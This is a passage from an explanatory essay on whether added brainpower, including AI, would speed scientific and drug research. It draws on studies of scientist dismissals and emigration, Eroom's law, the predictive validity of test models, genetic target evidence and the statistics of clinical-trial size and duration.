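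Output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output typically varies) in departments that lost 10% of their scientists, and by 0.05 in departments that lost 10% of their facilities. If output followed a bell curve, losing the scientists would move an average department from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, and losing the facilities would move it to the 48th. The damage from bombing did not last, but the damage from the dismissals persisted in the long run, and losing star scientists did the most harm.

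This is probably the best historical evidence that brains matter more than equipment, and the dismissals had little to do with how promising each department's research was. But it has limits as a guide to AI. Much research at that time needed little equipment compared with, say, particle physics today. Many of the dismissed scientists also went on working elsewhere, so other countries gained some of what German science lost.

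Losing 10% of its scientists can also do a department great harm even if adding 10% would have done little good. Similarly, if an air force has 100 planes and 100 pilots, losing ten pilots grounds ten planes, but hiring ten more puts no additional planes in the air.

The effect of losing scientists lasted longer than the effect of losing buildings, which suggests that scientists were harder to replace. Universities could rebuild a laboratory within years, but a leading physicist had taken decades to train and helped to attract other good physicists. AI might reverse this. If a university could start another copy of an AI expert whenever it needed one, laboratories would be slower to replace than experts.

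In related work, Waldinger studied the people who stayed. According to Clarivate, a company that tracks scientific publications, established scientists published about as much after losing colleagues in their own department as they had before, which surprised Waldinger. But younger mathematicians suffered from losing the professors around them. So good scientists seem to have mattered mainly through their own work and the people they trained or attracted, and less by making their colleagues more productive.

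### Chemists and mathematicians who emigrated

Many of the dismissed scientists went to the United States, adding to its supply of brainpower. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, studied the chemists among them, because chemists patent much of what they invent. They compared patenting by American inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting in the émigrés' fields rose by 31% relative to the others. It stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's summary of the paper, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

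The émigrés might have worked in fields that were about to grow quickly in America anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, which couldn't reflect later opportunities in America. They again found a substantial increase.

The established American inventors in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive. Patents rose because the émigrés attracted new researchers to those fields. This is good evidence that a few experts can redirect a lot of research, but weaker evidence that they increased the total amount of it. If some of these researchers would otherwise have worked on a different branch of chemistry, patents there would have fallen, and the comparison between fields would exaggerate the gain to chemistry as a whole.

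Mathematicians need hardly any equipment, so they should provide a purer test of whether more brainpower speeds up research. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West for decades when the Soviet Union collapsed and they became free to leave. More than 1,000 emigrated, about 30% of them to the United States, according to NBER's 2012 summary of Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. The paper compared Americans whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work to those whose research did not.

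American mathematicians whose fields overlapped with those of the Soviet mathematicians published less after 1992. They became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write very influential papers. The Soviet mathematicians roughly made up for the lost work, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the added brainpower greatly increased the total output of mathematics.

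Mathematics has no slow experiments, yet the arrival of hundreds of excellent Soviet mathematicians did little for total output. This is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it first appears, because universities had a limited number of jobs for mathematicians and journals had a limited number of pages. When a Soviet mathematician took a post that an American would otherwise have held, the number of people paid to do mathematics did not change. The total amount of thinking may therefore have barely risen, in which case the episode can't show what happens when it does. An AI system that does mathematics doesn't need a university post, though it does need electricity and computer chips.

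The episode counts more against the idea that better thinkers speed up progress. The newcomers included some of the world's best mathematicians and presumably displaced weaker ones, so we would expect total output to rise at least somewhat. A count of papers may have missed such an improvement, but any gain was too small to stand out.

### Does individual ability matter?

A decline in the average researcher's ability could also help to explain the fall in research productivity. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that this has happened. The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s, and if the most able people went into research first, later recruits must have been less able on average. Using earnings data, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability, meaning how productive they are at research,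 fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the American economy fell by a factor of eight between the 1960s and the 2000s. If researchers' ability had halved, that would account for a factor of two, leaving a fourfold fall to explain. Ekerdt and Wu expect the decline in ability to stop once the share of workers in research stops rising. The decline also wouldn't apply to AI in the same way, because a company that wants more AI researchers can copy its best one instead of hiring the next best.

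The estimate of 49% relies on a model of how people choose careers, but other evidence is consistent with it. In an appendix from July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu report that scientists and engineers in a survey that began in 1997 scored lower on a US military aptitude test than those in a survey that began in 1979. Other workers' scores did not show this decline. After adjusting for the year of the patent, the early patents of inventors who first received a patent in the 2010s also got over 40% fewer citations than those of inventors who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the newer inventors may have been less experienced rather than less able.

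Studies that follow talented teenagers into adulthood measure ability more directly. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule tracked contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for school students. Those who did best were especially likely to advance mathematics later. The high score itself might have helped them, for instance by getting them into a better university, and Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that they can't test this directly.

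Their other main finding partly supports the sceptics. Contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer papers, and received 56% fewer citations, than contestants from rich countries who had the same ability at 18 but better opportunities afterwards. This can mean that talent achieves much less without good universities, funding and colleagues. It can also mean that many of these people went into other work, in which case the world lost research they could have done.

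The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started in 1971, gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a test for university applicants, and followed the highest scorers for decades. Even within the top 1% of ability, children with higher scores were more likely to earn doctorates, publish scientific papers and obtain patents as adults. The differences in publications and patents remained among people with the same level of degree, so time spent in education does not fully explain them.

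Both studies concern exceptional people. Finland has data on a whole population because its armed forces test the intelligence of conscripts. *The Social Origins of Inventors*, by Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, linked the scores to patents and family background. Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) quotes the main result, which is that IQ accounts for 66% of the variation the model can explain in who becomes an inventor, and parents' education for 16%. For lawyers and doctors, parents' education matters most.

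The 66% is a share of the variation the model explains, which may be only a small part of why some people become inventors and others don't. It also depends on what else is in the model. An earlier draft, *Living the American Dream in Finland* (2016), included people's own education, which accounted for 81.7% of the explained variation, while IQ accounted for 16.8%. Since intelligent people tend to get more education, the data can't cleanly separate the effects of the two.

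These studies make it hard to believe that intelligence is unimportant in research. But they compare people within the same system of laboratories, grants and jobs, so they don't show how much the whole system would gain if everyone in it were more intelligent. Suppose astronomers share one telescope that can make 100 observations a year, and the cleverest astronomers get most of the time on it. A study of their careers would find that intelligence strongly predicts discoveries. If all the astronomers became cleverer, they would choose their observations better and perhaps discover more, but they would still get only 100 observations a year. We couldn't estimate the size of that gain from the study.

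The Soviet emigration is a real example of this problem. The mathematicians who arrived were very able and did well, but much of their success meant losses for those already there. A study of only the newcomers would have missed those losses.

In research on precocious children, higher scores within the top 1% predict more patents decades later. This counts against the sceptical idea that intelligence stops helping above a fairly ordinary level. But even the highest scorers are within the human range, so the trend may not extend to a superintelligence.

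## Why did better tools and more candidates not produce more drugs?

From 1950 to about 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending halved roughly every nine years, a hundredfold fall overall. Jack Scannell, a neuroscientist who became an investment analyst, and three co-authors named the trend "Eroom's law" in 2012. Eroom is Moore spelled backwards, because the trend looks like Moore's law in reverse.

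Drug researchers' tools improved enormously over the same period, which makes Eroom's law the best-known evidence for the "nerd's fallacy" objection. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. New methods of synthesis raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster after the 1970s. The labour of working out a protein's shape with X-rays fell at least a thousandfold in 50 years, and the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the resulting drug candidates were more likely to fail in clinical trials than those of the 1970s.

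Eroom's law describes a fall in the number of new drugs per dollar of R&D spending, but the number of new drugs did not itself fall. As Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the FDA approved 20 to 30 a year until about 2010 and has approved roughly twice as many since, but spending per drug grew enormously. The ratio also gives a Covid vaccine that let billions of people return to normal life the same weight as a pill that slightly helps a few patients. Bloom and colleagues, who count research differently, found only a fivefold fall between 1970 and 2014, whereas halving every nine years would have meant a more than 20-fold fall by 2010. The exact size of the decline is therefore debatable, but no reasonable way of counting shows the large improvement that better tools seemed likely to bring.

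The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell's essay describes a modest rise since then, but in Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* (2026), Scannell says the ratio has stayed roughly flat. Many of the additional drugs are for rare diseases, so fewer patients could take each one.

### Four explanations

The 2012 paper proposed four causes, and Scannell still thinks they are broadly right for the period up to 2010.

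He calls one of them the "better than the Beatles" problem, as if every new song had to be better than the Beatles' songs and their records cost almost nothing. New drugs have to compete with old ones, which don't wear out. When a patent expires, other companies sell the same drug as a generic, often at around 10% of the original price. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% today. A new pill for high blood pressure may be no harder to invent than it used to be, but hardly anyone needs it, so companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, on which research has mostly failed. More intelligence wouldn't remove the competition from old drugs, but it might overcome it if it led to drugs that are much better instead of slightly better.

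Another cause is the "cautious regulator". In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress tightened the rules for approving drugs. The rules became stricter after later scandals and have rarely been loosened. Scannell would now choose a different name, because regulators mostly reflect what society expects of them. Doctors in the 1950s often treated patients as "experimental material". This may have been very productive, but few people would want to go back to it.

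Companies also had a habit of throwing money at problems. Research was so profitable from the 1960s to about 2000 that they could add staff to deal with almost any difficulty, and a large budget brought status. The industry's profits were about twice its research spending in the early 1960s, but research spending now exceeds profits. Scannell thinks the habit has weakened a little as returns have fallen.

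Finally, the "brute-force bias" is a tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and the mass screening of compounds raise the odds that a molecule will be safe and effective in people.

Generics, caution and overspending could have lowered the ratio however intelligent the industry's scientists were. This challenges the expectation that machine intelligence alone will fix drug development, but it doesn't explain why such huge gains in the tools did so little to offset these causes. The brute-force bias might explain this, if the gains were worth much less than they seemed. Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed to the fall, and Scannell's essay criticizes researchers for proposing many causes without ranking them.

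A popular alternative explanation is that companies picked the low-hanging fruit first. Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this seldom specify what the fruit is, and tend to judge how hard it was to reach by how much it cost, which makes the explanation circular. They suggest that the fruit is good ways of testing drugs, rather than the drugs themselves or the ideas for them.

### Why a better test beats more candidates

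A company can't try thousands of molecules on patients, so it first tries them on something else, such as cells in a dish or mice with an artificial version of the disease. The predictive validity of such a test model is how well its results predict the results in patients. Scannell and Bosley measure it with a correlation, r, where 1 means the model ranks candidates in the same order as testing them in patients would, and 0 means that using the model to choose candidates is no better than choosing at random.

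Suppose a company tests N candidates and picks the one with the top score. We measure both the scores and the candidates' true quality (how well they would do in patients) in standard deviations above the average, and assume that they follow bell curves. A candidate that scores y on the test then has an expected true quality of r times y. With r at 0.5, for example, a molecule that scores 4 will on average turn out to be a 2, because part of its high score was luck or a peculiarity of the test. For the company's pick, this gives:

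expected true quality = r × (expected top score among N candidates)

The expected top score is about 2.51 for 100 candidates, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. It rises slowly because very high scores are rare. The table shows the expected true quality of the pick.

| Candidates tested | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 2.31 | 3.08 |
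| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 3.89 |

A company that tests 100 candidates with r at 0.8 gets a slightly better drug (2.01) than a rival that tests 10,000 with r at 0.5 (1.93). If the rival improved its test enough to raise r from 0.5 to 0.6, it would gain as much as from testing about 30 times as many candidates.

Scannell and Bosley's own calculation measures something slightly different, the share of candidates passing the test that are good enough to succeed in patients. They assume that good candidates are rare, either one in a hundred or one in 100,000. Over much of the range they examined, raising r by 0.1 improves that share more than testing ten times as many candidates does, and sometimes more than testing a hundred times as many. They got similar results with several, but not all, of the other assumptions they tried about the shape of the curves. The result applies to the early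 stages of research, before trials in people, when most candidates are bad.

*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022), the follow-up by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, estimates that if all the work before human trials is treated as one test, raising its r from 0.5 to 0.6 could be worth tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters trials. But few people would notice the improvement, because telling an r of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with any confidence would take hundreds of drugs whose effects in patients are already known. By contrast, everyone in the industry can see when a new machine screens ten times as many compounds as the old one.

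More candidates do help when the test is good. In the table, going from 100 candidates to a million adds 0.71 when r is 0.3 but 1.88 when r is 0.8. If r is 0, it adds nothing.

Companies can also use several tests in a row, but several weak tests can still do worse than one strong test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test that has an r of 0.9, a company has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With three tests in a row, each with an r of 0.6, it has to screen 70, and a larger share of the candidates that pass are bad. Adding a test can even make the final choice worse if its results correlate strongly with the previous test's but only weakly with results in patients.

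### Did the tests get worse?

To explain Eroom's law, Scannell and Bosley add to this arithmetic the hypothesis that researchers stop using good models once those models have led to good drugs. For example, researchers had good animal models of stomach acid and used them to find safe and effective ulcer drugs. Those drugs are now cheap generics, so companies have little reason to use the models again. A bad model of Alzheimer's disease never leads to a cure, so researchers keep using it because they have nothing better. The average r of the models in use would therefore fall over time. The table suggests that a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 would cancel out a hundredfold increase in the number of candidates.

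Nobody has measured this decline directly, and it would be very hard to do. Only candidates that did well in the earlier tests reach patients, so we don't find out how many good drugs the tests rejected. Scannell and colleagues compare predictive validity to dark matter, which explains a lot of what astronomers see but can't be observed directly.

The indirect evidence is fairly good. Every drug that enters human trials has already worked in some test model, yet 51% of the Phase II trials run between 2005 and 2015 missed their main goal, according to *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome*. Around 1930, researchers looking for antibacterial drugs tried a few hundred compounds on infected animals, and they had more success than companies that screened some ten million compounds against single bacterial proteins around 2000. The earlier researchers could find the easiest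 drugs first, but that seems unlikely to fully explain why they did better with about one ten-thousandth as many compounds.

James Black's group, which developed an early class of ulcer drugs in the 1970s, did some of its work in live animals. Scannell told Lubroth that each design-make-test loop (proposing a molecule, making it, measuring it and proposing a better one) was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds. But it showed the drug's effect on stomach acid, its side effects and how the body handled it, all at the same time. When companies later screened for molecules that bind tightly to one protein, they often ended up with compounds that were bad in every other respect, and it was too late to fix them.

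In cancer research, poor tests have stayed in use for decades. From 1955, the US National Cancer Institute routinely screened compounds on two lines of mouse leukaemia cells, and in 1985 it switched to 60 lines of human cancer cells. Cells in such lines multiply quickly. The drugs from these screens could cure childhood leukaemias and a few other rare cancers, but did little for most patients with advanced tumours. The drugs mainly kill dividing cells, and while some blood cancers double in mass every one to four days, some colon cancers take ten weeks or more.

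From about 2000, companies focused on drugs that target the genes driving a cancer. Most of their laboratory tumours were genetically uniform, but an advanced cancer usually contains many genetically different groups of cells, some of which survive the drug. In 2010, researchers engineered mice whose tumours had more realistic genetic variety, and switching off the main cancer gene in these mice lost most of its benefit. By 2018, only about 5% of Americans with advanced cancer could expect to benefit from an approved drug of this type.

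A new test can also make a whole class of drugs possible. Companies had no practical way to develop drugs that directly target the hepatitis C virus until virologists built "replicons", pieces of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves inside cells in a dish. Chemists could then screen and improve compounds, which led to some of the most successful drugs of recent decades. Building the replicon took both ingenuity and laboratory work, so sceptics and optimists about AI can both cite it as evidence.

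### Targets that nature has already tested

The best-documented way to raise predictive validity is to use evidence from human genetics. If people born with a variant that makes a certain protein less active get less heart disease than others, a drug that blocks the protein will probably protect the heart. The variant provides a natural experiment on the drug target in humans instead of mice.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, measured how much this helps. They collected 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from development programmes added to an industry database since 2000, and looked for genetic studies linking the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one. Programmes with such a link were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market as programmes without one. For diseases caused by a single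 gene, they were 3.7 times as likely. The advantage appeared mainly in Phases II and III, which test whether a drug works, as we would expect if genetic evidence helps identify which targets matter in a disease.

About 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and about one active programme in 20 has genetic support. If every programme had it, and the ratio of success rates with and without it stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise to roughly 24%. The same number of trials would then produce more than twice as many new drugs, though about three in four candidates would still fail.

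Researchers found most of this genetic evidence only after the drug programme had begun. For example, large genetic studies have confirmed the targets of statins and some older diabetes drugs, as *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* notes, but doctors were already prescribing those drugs. So the figure of 2.6 shows that genetics could have predicted success, but it does not quite show that companies do 2.6 times better when they use genetics to choose targets. But *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) found that for single-gene diseases, the genetic evidence available at a given time did predict later success.

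The result has held up in newer work. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, rebuilt the analysis with their own software and got 2.63. They got 2.92 with trial data from a different, carefully curated public source. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, a separate study that left out cancer, reports 2.76. But when Kostiuk and colleagues pooled several public trial databases, the ratio fell to 1.52. This is partly because 36% of programmes in the pooled data counted as successes, instead of 14%, which leaves less room for one group to do several times better than another. They also blame looser records of which disease each drug was for.

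Genetic evidence is much more useful for sorting drugs already in trials than for finding new ones. By 2020, studies had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes, not counting those that cause it on their own, and only one was the target of a marketed drug for the disease. Of 645 genes found since then, two were targets of such drugs. Many of the other genes may encode proteins that are hard to reach with a drug, or that need boosting, which is often harder than blocking. Starting from a genetic discovery has also been slow, with the first trial coming an average of 13 years after the discovery and approval after 21.

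### What would better tests take?

This history is strong evidence that drug development is not short of ideas. Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have tried in people only 1.1% of the gene-disease pairs that have genetic support. In 2018, around 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials based on results from test models that, according to Scannell's essay, nearly everyone involved believed were inadequate. When r is 0.5, an AI that proposed a million promising molecules instead of the chemists' 10,000 would improve the pick in the table from 1.93 to 2.43. Raising r to 0.63 would achieve the same improvement with the original 10,000.

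But the arithmetic isn't evidence against better judgement, because judgement is part of r. Scannell and colleagues count anything that scores candidates as a "decision tool", including a computer model, an experienced chemist's gut feeling or a committee's vote. They note that a biased or careless committee can do far worse than its information allows. Someone who drew better conclusions from the same mice and cell cultures would raise r without a new experiment. So Eroom's law shows only that more of the thinking that generates candidates achieved little, not that intelligence in general achieves little.

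Some evidence suggests that the industry could make much better use of what it already knows. Researchers had known since the 1960s that a tumour's growth rate predicts its response to the older cancer drugs, but they kept testing those drugs on fast-growing cells. One review of the documents companies had prepared for 28 drugs entering Phase I found that fewer than a third justified the choice of animal model and none discussed the alternatives. Assessing animal models properly is mostly desk work. For Alzheimer's disease, Scannell and colleagues estimate that an expert would need several weeks to set up the criteria and then a week or two for each type of mouse or rat. AI could make this kind of work very cheap.

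Beyond some point, though, more intelligence doesn't help without better evidence, because experiments on mice can't reveal biology that mice don't share with patients. Scannell told Lubroth that in much of biology, computers are limited by the data rather than the algorithm, and that an AI fed with results from bad models will just produce wrong answers faster. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery*, from November 2026, gives some support to this. It compared ways of identifying the gene responsible when a genetic study links a stretch of DNA to a disease. Across 445 diseases, two elaborate methods were no better than choosing the nearest gene at predicting which genes became targets of approved drugs. These methods are nowhere near superintelligent, so the result shows only that the obvious ways of analyzing these data more cleverly didn't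 help.

New human data take time to collect. The US National Institute of Mental Health funded a project called Fast-MAS to find a better early test for drugs against anhedonia, the inability to enjoy things, which is common in depression. About 90 people took either a drug or a placebo and had their brains scanned while they waited to win or lose money. The drug moved brain responses towards normal, and two large companies then started work that built on the project. Scannell and colleagues describe the project as slow, partly because it had to make a new kind of measurement work in the same way at many sites.

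Even when people know how to build a better model, they may have little reason to pay for it. Cancer researchers have told Scannell that they know their models are poor. But if a company built a better one and found a new target with it, its rivals would learn the target as soon as the early trial results came out, and could make their own drugs against it without paying for the model. A new molecule, by contrast, is easy to patent. In March 2022, the ten largest contract research companies, whose line of work includes much of the testing, were worth about 7.5% as much as the ten largest drug companies. Scientists who work on a disease hesitate to call its standard model useless because they fear managers will cut their programmes. University researchers don't build their reputations by spending years checking whether a mouse responds to old drugs as people do.

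Some companies have found ways to profit from better prediction anyway. Vertex and Regeneron concentrate on diseases with unusually strong genetic evidence, according to the trade publication Drug Target Review. But rivals can read the same genetic studies, so they crowd onto the same targets. Scannell and colleagues suggest that companies with many drugs in the same field should jointly pay for better models, if competition law allows it. AI could reduce the need for joint funding by making models cheaper to build, but it wouldn't stop rivals from pursuing the same targets.

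For such reasons, Scannell calls the use of AI in drug research a "sociotechnical" problem, one that requires markets, rules and working habits to change together, and he finds the wilder forecasts "preposterous". He compares it to the electrification of American factories, which used to run on one big steam engine that drove every machine through belts and shafts. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the belts, and productivity barely improved. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as they rebuilt the factories around small motors at each workplace. The comparison is a good argument against expecting a revolution in drug research within a few years, but it doesn't show that the eventual gains will be small, since the factories did become far more productive. AI might also help people work out how to reorganize drug research, which the motors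 could not do for the factory owners.

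## Why do clinical trials take years, and how much could they be shortened?

A company that always picked the right drug candidate would still have to show that the drug works in people. Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The figures come from IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers.

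Other estimates run from seven to 16 years, largely because people start and stop the clock at different points. BIO, the US biotech trade association, gives an average of 10.5 years from Phase I to approval. Aitken (2024) gives 11 to 16 years from the first patent filing or the first human subject to the drug's launch. Adding up only the trials gives a lower figure because it leaves out the time drugs wait between them. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that those gaps grew by three months in 2025.

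Most drugs fail during clinical development. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analysed 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, each testing one drug against one disease.

| Stage | Share of programmes that got through |
|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 28.0% |
| Phase III | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% |
| All stages | 6.7% |

A similar analysis published in 2014 put the overall rate at 10.4%, the source of the common one-in-ten figure. Part of the fall since then reflects a change in Phase I. Companies used to check mainly safety at that stage, often in healthy volunteers, and over 75% of programmes passed in 2006–08. Now they often enrol patients and look for early signs of benefit, and fewer than 40% passed in 2021–23. Dropping a bad drug early saves money, so this part of the decline may be good news. But success rates in Phases II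 and III have fallen too.

The success rate also depends on what we count. If a company tries a drug against five cancers and wins approval for one, Chancellor's method records one success and four failures. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counts each drug once, and finds that an average of 14.3% of drugs entering Phase I at 18 large companies won a first approval. It is also much harder to develop drugs for some diseases than for others. In Chancellor's data, the overall rate is 19.1% for blood diseases but 4.7% for cancer.

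Estimates of cost vary even more. Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2018) put the median cost of a trial that supported an approval in 2015 or 2016 at $19 million. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) estimated that companies spend $965 million on human trials for each approved drug, or $1.46 billion if we add what the money could have earned elsewhere. Both estimates could be right, because the larger figures include the trials of all the drugs that failed. (DiMasi and colleagues also relied on confidential data from companies, which outsiders can't check.)

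### Biology, statistics and organisation

Clinical trials take years partly for biological reasons. An antibiotic can cure an infection within days, but people with early Alzheimer's disease decline so slowly that trials usually follow them for about 18 months, and adding patients doesn't make the disease progress faster.

Trials also take time because researchers need enough patients to tell the drug's effect from chance. Patients differ, and some get better or worse by luck.

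The rest of the time goes to organisation. In the United States, ethics approval and contract negotiations can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a reform plan from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The National Cancer Institute recommends that hospitals take no more than 90 days to get ready for a trial, but some take well over 160. Companies also change their trial plans midway, and an HHS study found that they could have wholly or partly avoided 45% of these changes.

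Recruitment took 16.3 months in 2025. How long it takes depends on how well hospitals are run and how many patients the trial needs for statistical reasons. Even a well-run hospital will take longer to find 1,000 patients than 50.

### How many patients does a trial need?

Suppose a trial compares a new drug with a placebo in two groups of equal size. The hazard ratio is the rate at which patients on the drug have some bad event, such as a heart attack, divided by the rate in the other group. At a ratio of 0.8, the drug prevents about a fifth of heart attacks. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. They also usually want two-sided significance of 5%, meaning that a useless drug would have only a 5% chance of producing a difference this convincing in either direction. The number of events they need is then approximately:

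events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln(hazard ratio))²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 comes from the power, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives the number of events needed instead of the number of patients, because a trial in which nobody has a heart attack can't show that the drug prevents them. A trial therefore needs more patients when the event is rarer. The last two columns assume that 10% or 60% of the placebo group have an event during the trial.

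| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Patients needed (10% have an event) | Patients needed (60% have an event) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,828 | 30,000 | 4,900 |
| 0.8 | 631 | 7,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 1,500 | 240 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 530 | 80 |

A trial of a drug that prevents 60% of events needs about a seventeenth as many events as a trial of one that prevents 20%. Researchers can also shorten the trial of the stronger drug by enrolling more patients and following each for less time. If 5% of the placebo group have a heart attack each year, a trial of the weaker drug needs about 14,000 patient-years, such as 3,500 people for four years. A trial of the stronger drug needs about 1,070, so 4,300 people for three months would be enough. This works only if the drug acts immediately and hospitals can quickly find 4,300 people.

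A drug's effectiveness doesn't reduce the number of patients needed to test its safety, because a drug that prevents heart attacks could still damage the liver. If a harm affects a fraction p of patients, the chance that none of n patients suffers it is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the "rule of three". To be reasonably sure that a drug causes a particular serious harm in fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers must therefore treat about 3,000 people and see no cases.

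Even 3,000 patients are enough only if the harm is very rare without the drug. Suppose 1% of patients would have had a stroke anyway and the drug raises this to 1.1%, again one extra stroke per 1,000 patients. At the usual power and significance level, a trial would need about 160,000 patients in each group to detect the difference. No company runs trials that large, and doctors usually discover such harms after approval, if at all.

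How much risk to rule out before approving a drug is partly a choice. For a drug taken for years to treat a condition that isn't life-threatening, international guidelines generally recommend treating about 1,500 people before approval, at least 100 of them for a year. By the rule of three, data from 1,500 patients can rule out a harm that affects one in 500, but for harms that take a year to appear, data from 100 patients can rule out only one that affects one in 33. Regulators accept much less safety data for drugs that treat a fatal cancer.

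An AI that could reliably predict liver damage might justify smaller trials. But to check its reliability, researchers would have to compare its predictions with what happened to many thousands of patients. Companies already have some of this data from past trials, though mostly for drugs similar to existing ones.

### The dispute over one-year trials

Amodei argued in 2024 that trials are slow in large part because researchers have to evaluate "drugs that barely work". The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a very large trial to show it is worth taking. He noted that Covid-19 vaccines, which worked very well, took nine months, and suggested that two months should have been enough. He thought a delay of about one year per drug would be compatible with his forecast for biology.

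Amodei returned to the subject in early 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said trials would go much faster than usual, "but not infinitely fast", and Patel then supposed, for the sake of argument, that they would take a year. In a reply to the interview, Teslo wrongly attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, though it is close to what Amodei had written two years earlier.

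Teslo objects that the success rate of trials is separate from their speed. Hospitals still have to recruit patients, ship temperature-sensitive vials and wait for the outcome, however good the drug is. Trials also teach researchers about the disease, besides confirming that a drug works. AI systems in drug development have learned mostly from cells and animals, and Teslo argues that they won't predict human results with near-certainty until they have far more data from early human trials. Slow trials would delay that data, and with it any AI accurate enough to make trials a formality.

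The formula above supports Teslo's distinction, but the distinction leaves out how well a drug works. Even if everyone were certain that a drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, a trial to prove it would still need 631 events. But Amodei's argument is about how well drugs work, not how likely they are to work at all, and a trial of a drug that prevented 60% of heart attacks would need only 37 events.

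Some readers of Teslo's reply made a related objection in the comments at Asimov Press. One wrote that if every patient with a chronic disease became healthy within months of taking a new drug, nobody would need a 15-year cycle of studies to show that it worked. One real case a little like this is imatinib, a drug for a type of leukaemia. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients who received an adequate dose. Regulators approved the drug in 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it.

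That is a strong precedent for the critics, although it still took three years rather than one, and imatinib treated a disease that was usually fatal. A pill to keep healthy people from ageing would have to meet a much higher safety standard. Trials of the commenter's imaginary drug would soon show its benefits, but patients' good health after a few months couldn't rule out a cancer that takes five years to appear.

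### Osteoporosis and surrogate endpoints

Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones fragile, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, in which results predict well how drugs will work in people. Phase III trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with an average of 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage development, though millions of people need better treatment.

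Teslo blames the endpoint, the outcome that a trial measures. Fractures are rare even among people at high risk, and they depend on falls as well as bones. Phase III trials therefore typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

We can roughly reproduce these numbers. Suppose 2% of patients on an existing drug break a bone each year, and a new drug lowers that rate by a fifth. A three-year trial would need about 11,700 patients. If the new drug halved the rate instead, about 1,450 would be enough. The osteoporosis case is good evidence that reliable drugs don't guarantee cheap trials, but it doesn't show what would happen with much more effective drugs. Those may not be possible, since a drug for bones doesn't stop people from falling.

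Researchers could avoid most of the wait by using a surrogate endpoint, an earlier marker that stands in for the outcome that matters. For osteoporosis, the obvious marker is bone density, which a scan can measure long before most patients have a fracture. The FDA accepted it at the end of 2025, after a 12-year campaign. Teslo attributes the delay to practical obstacles rather than the science. The data were scattered among companies, hardly anyone wanted to pay for work that would benefit every competitor, and the FDA's procedure was long and opaque.

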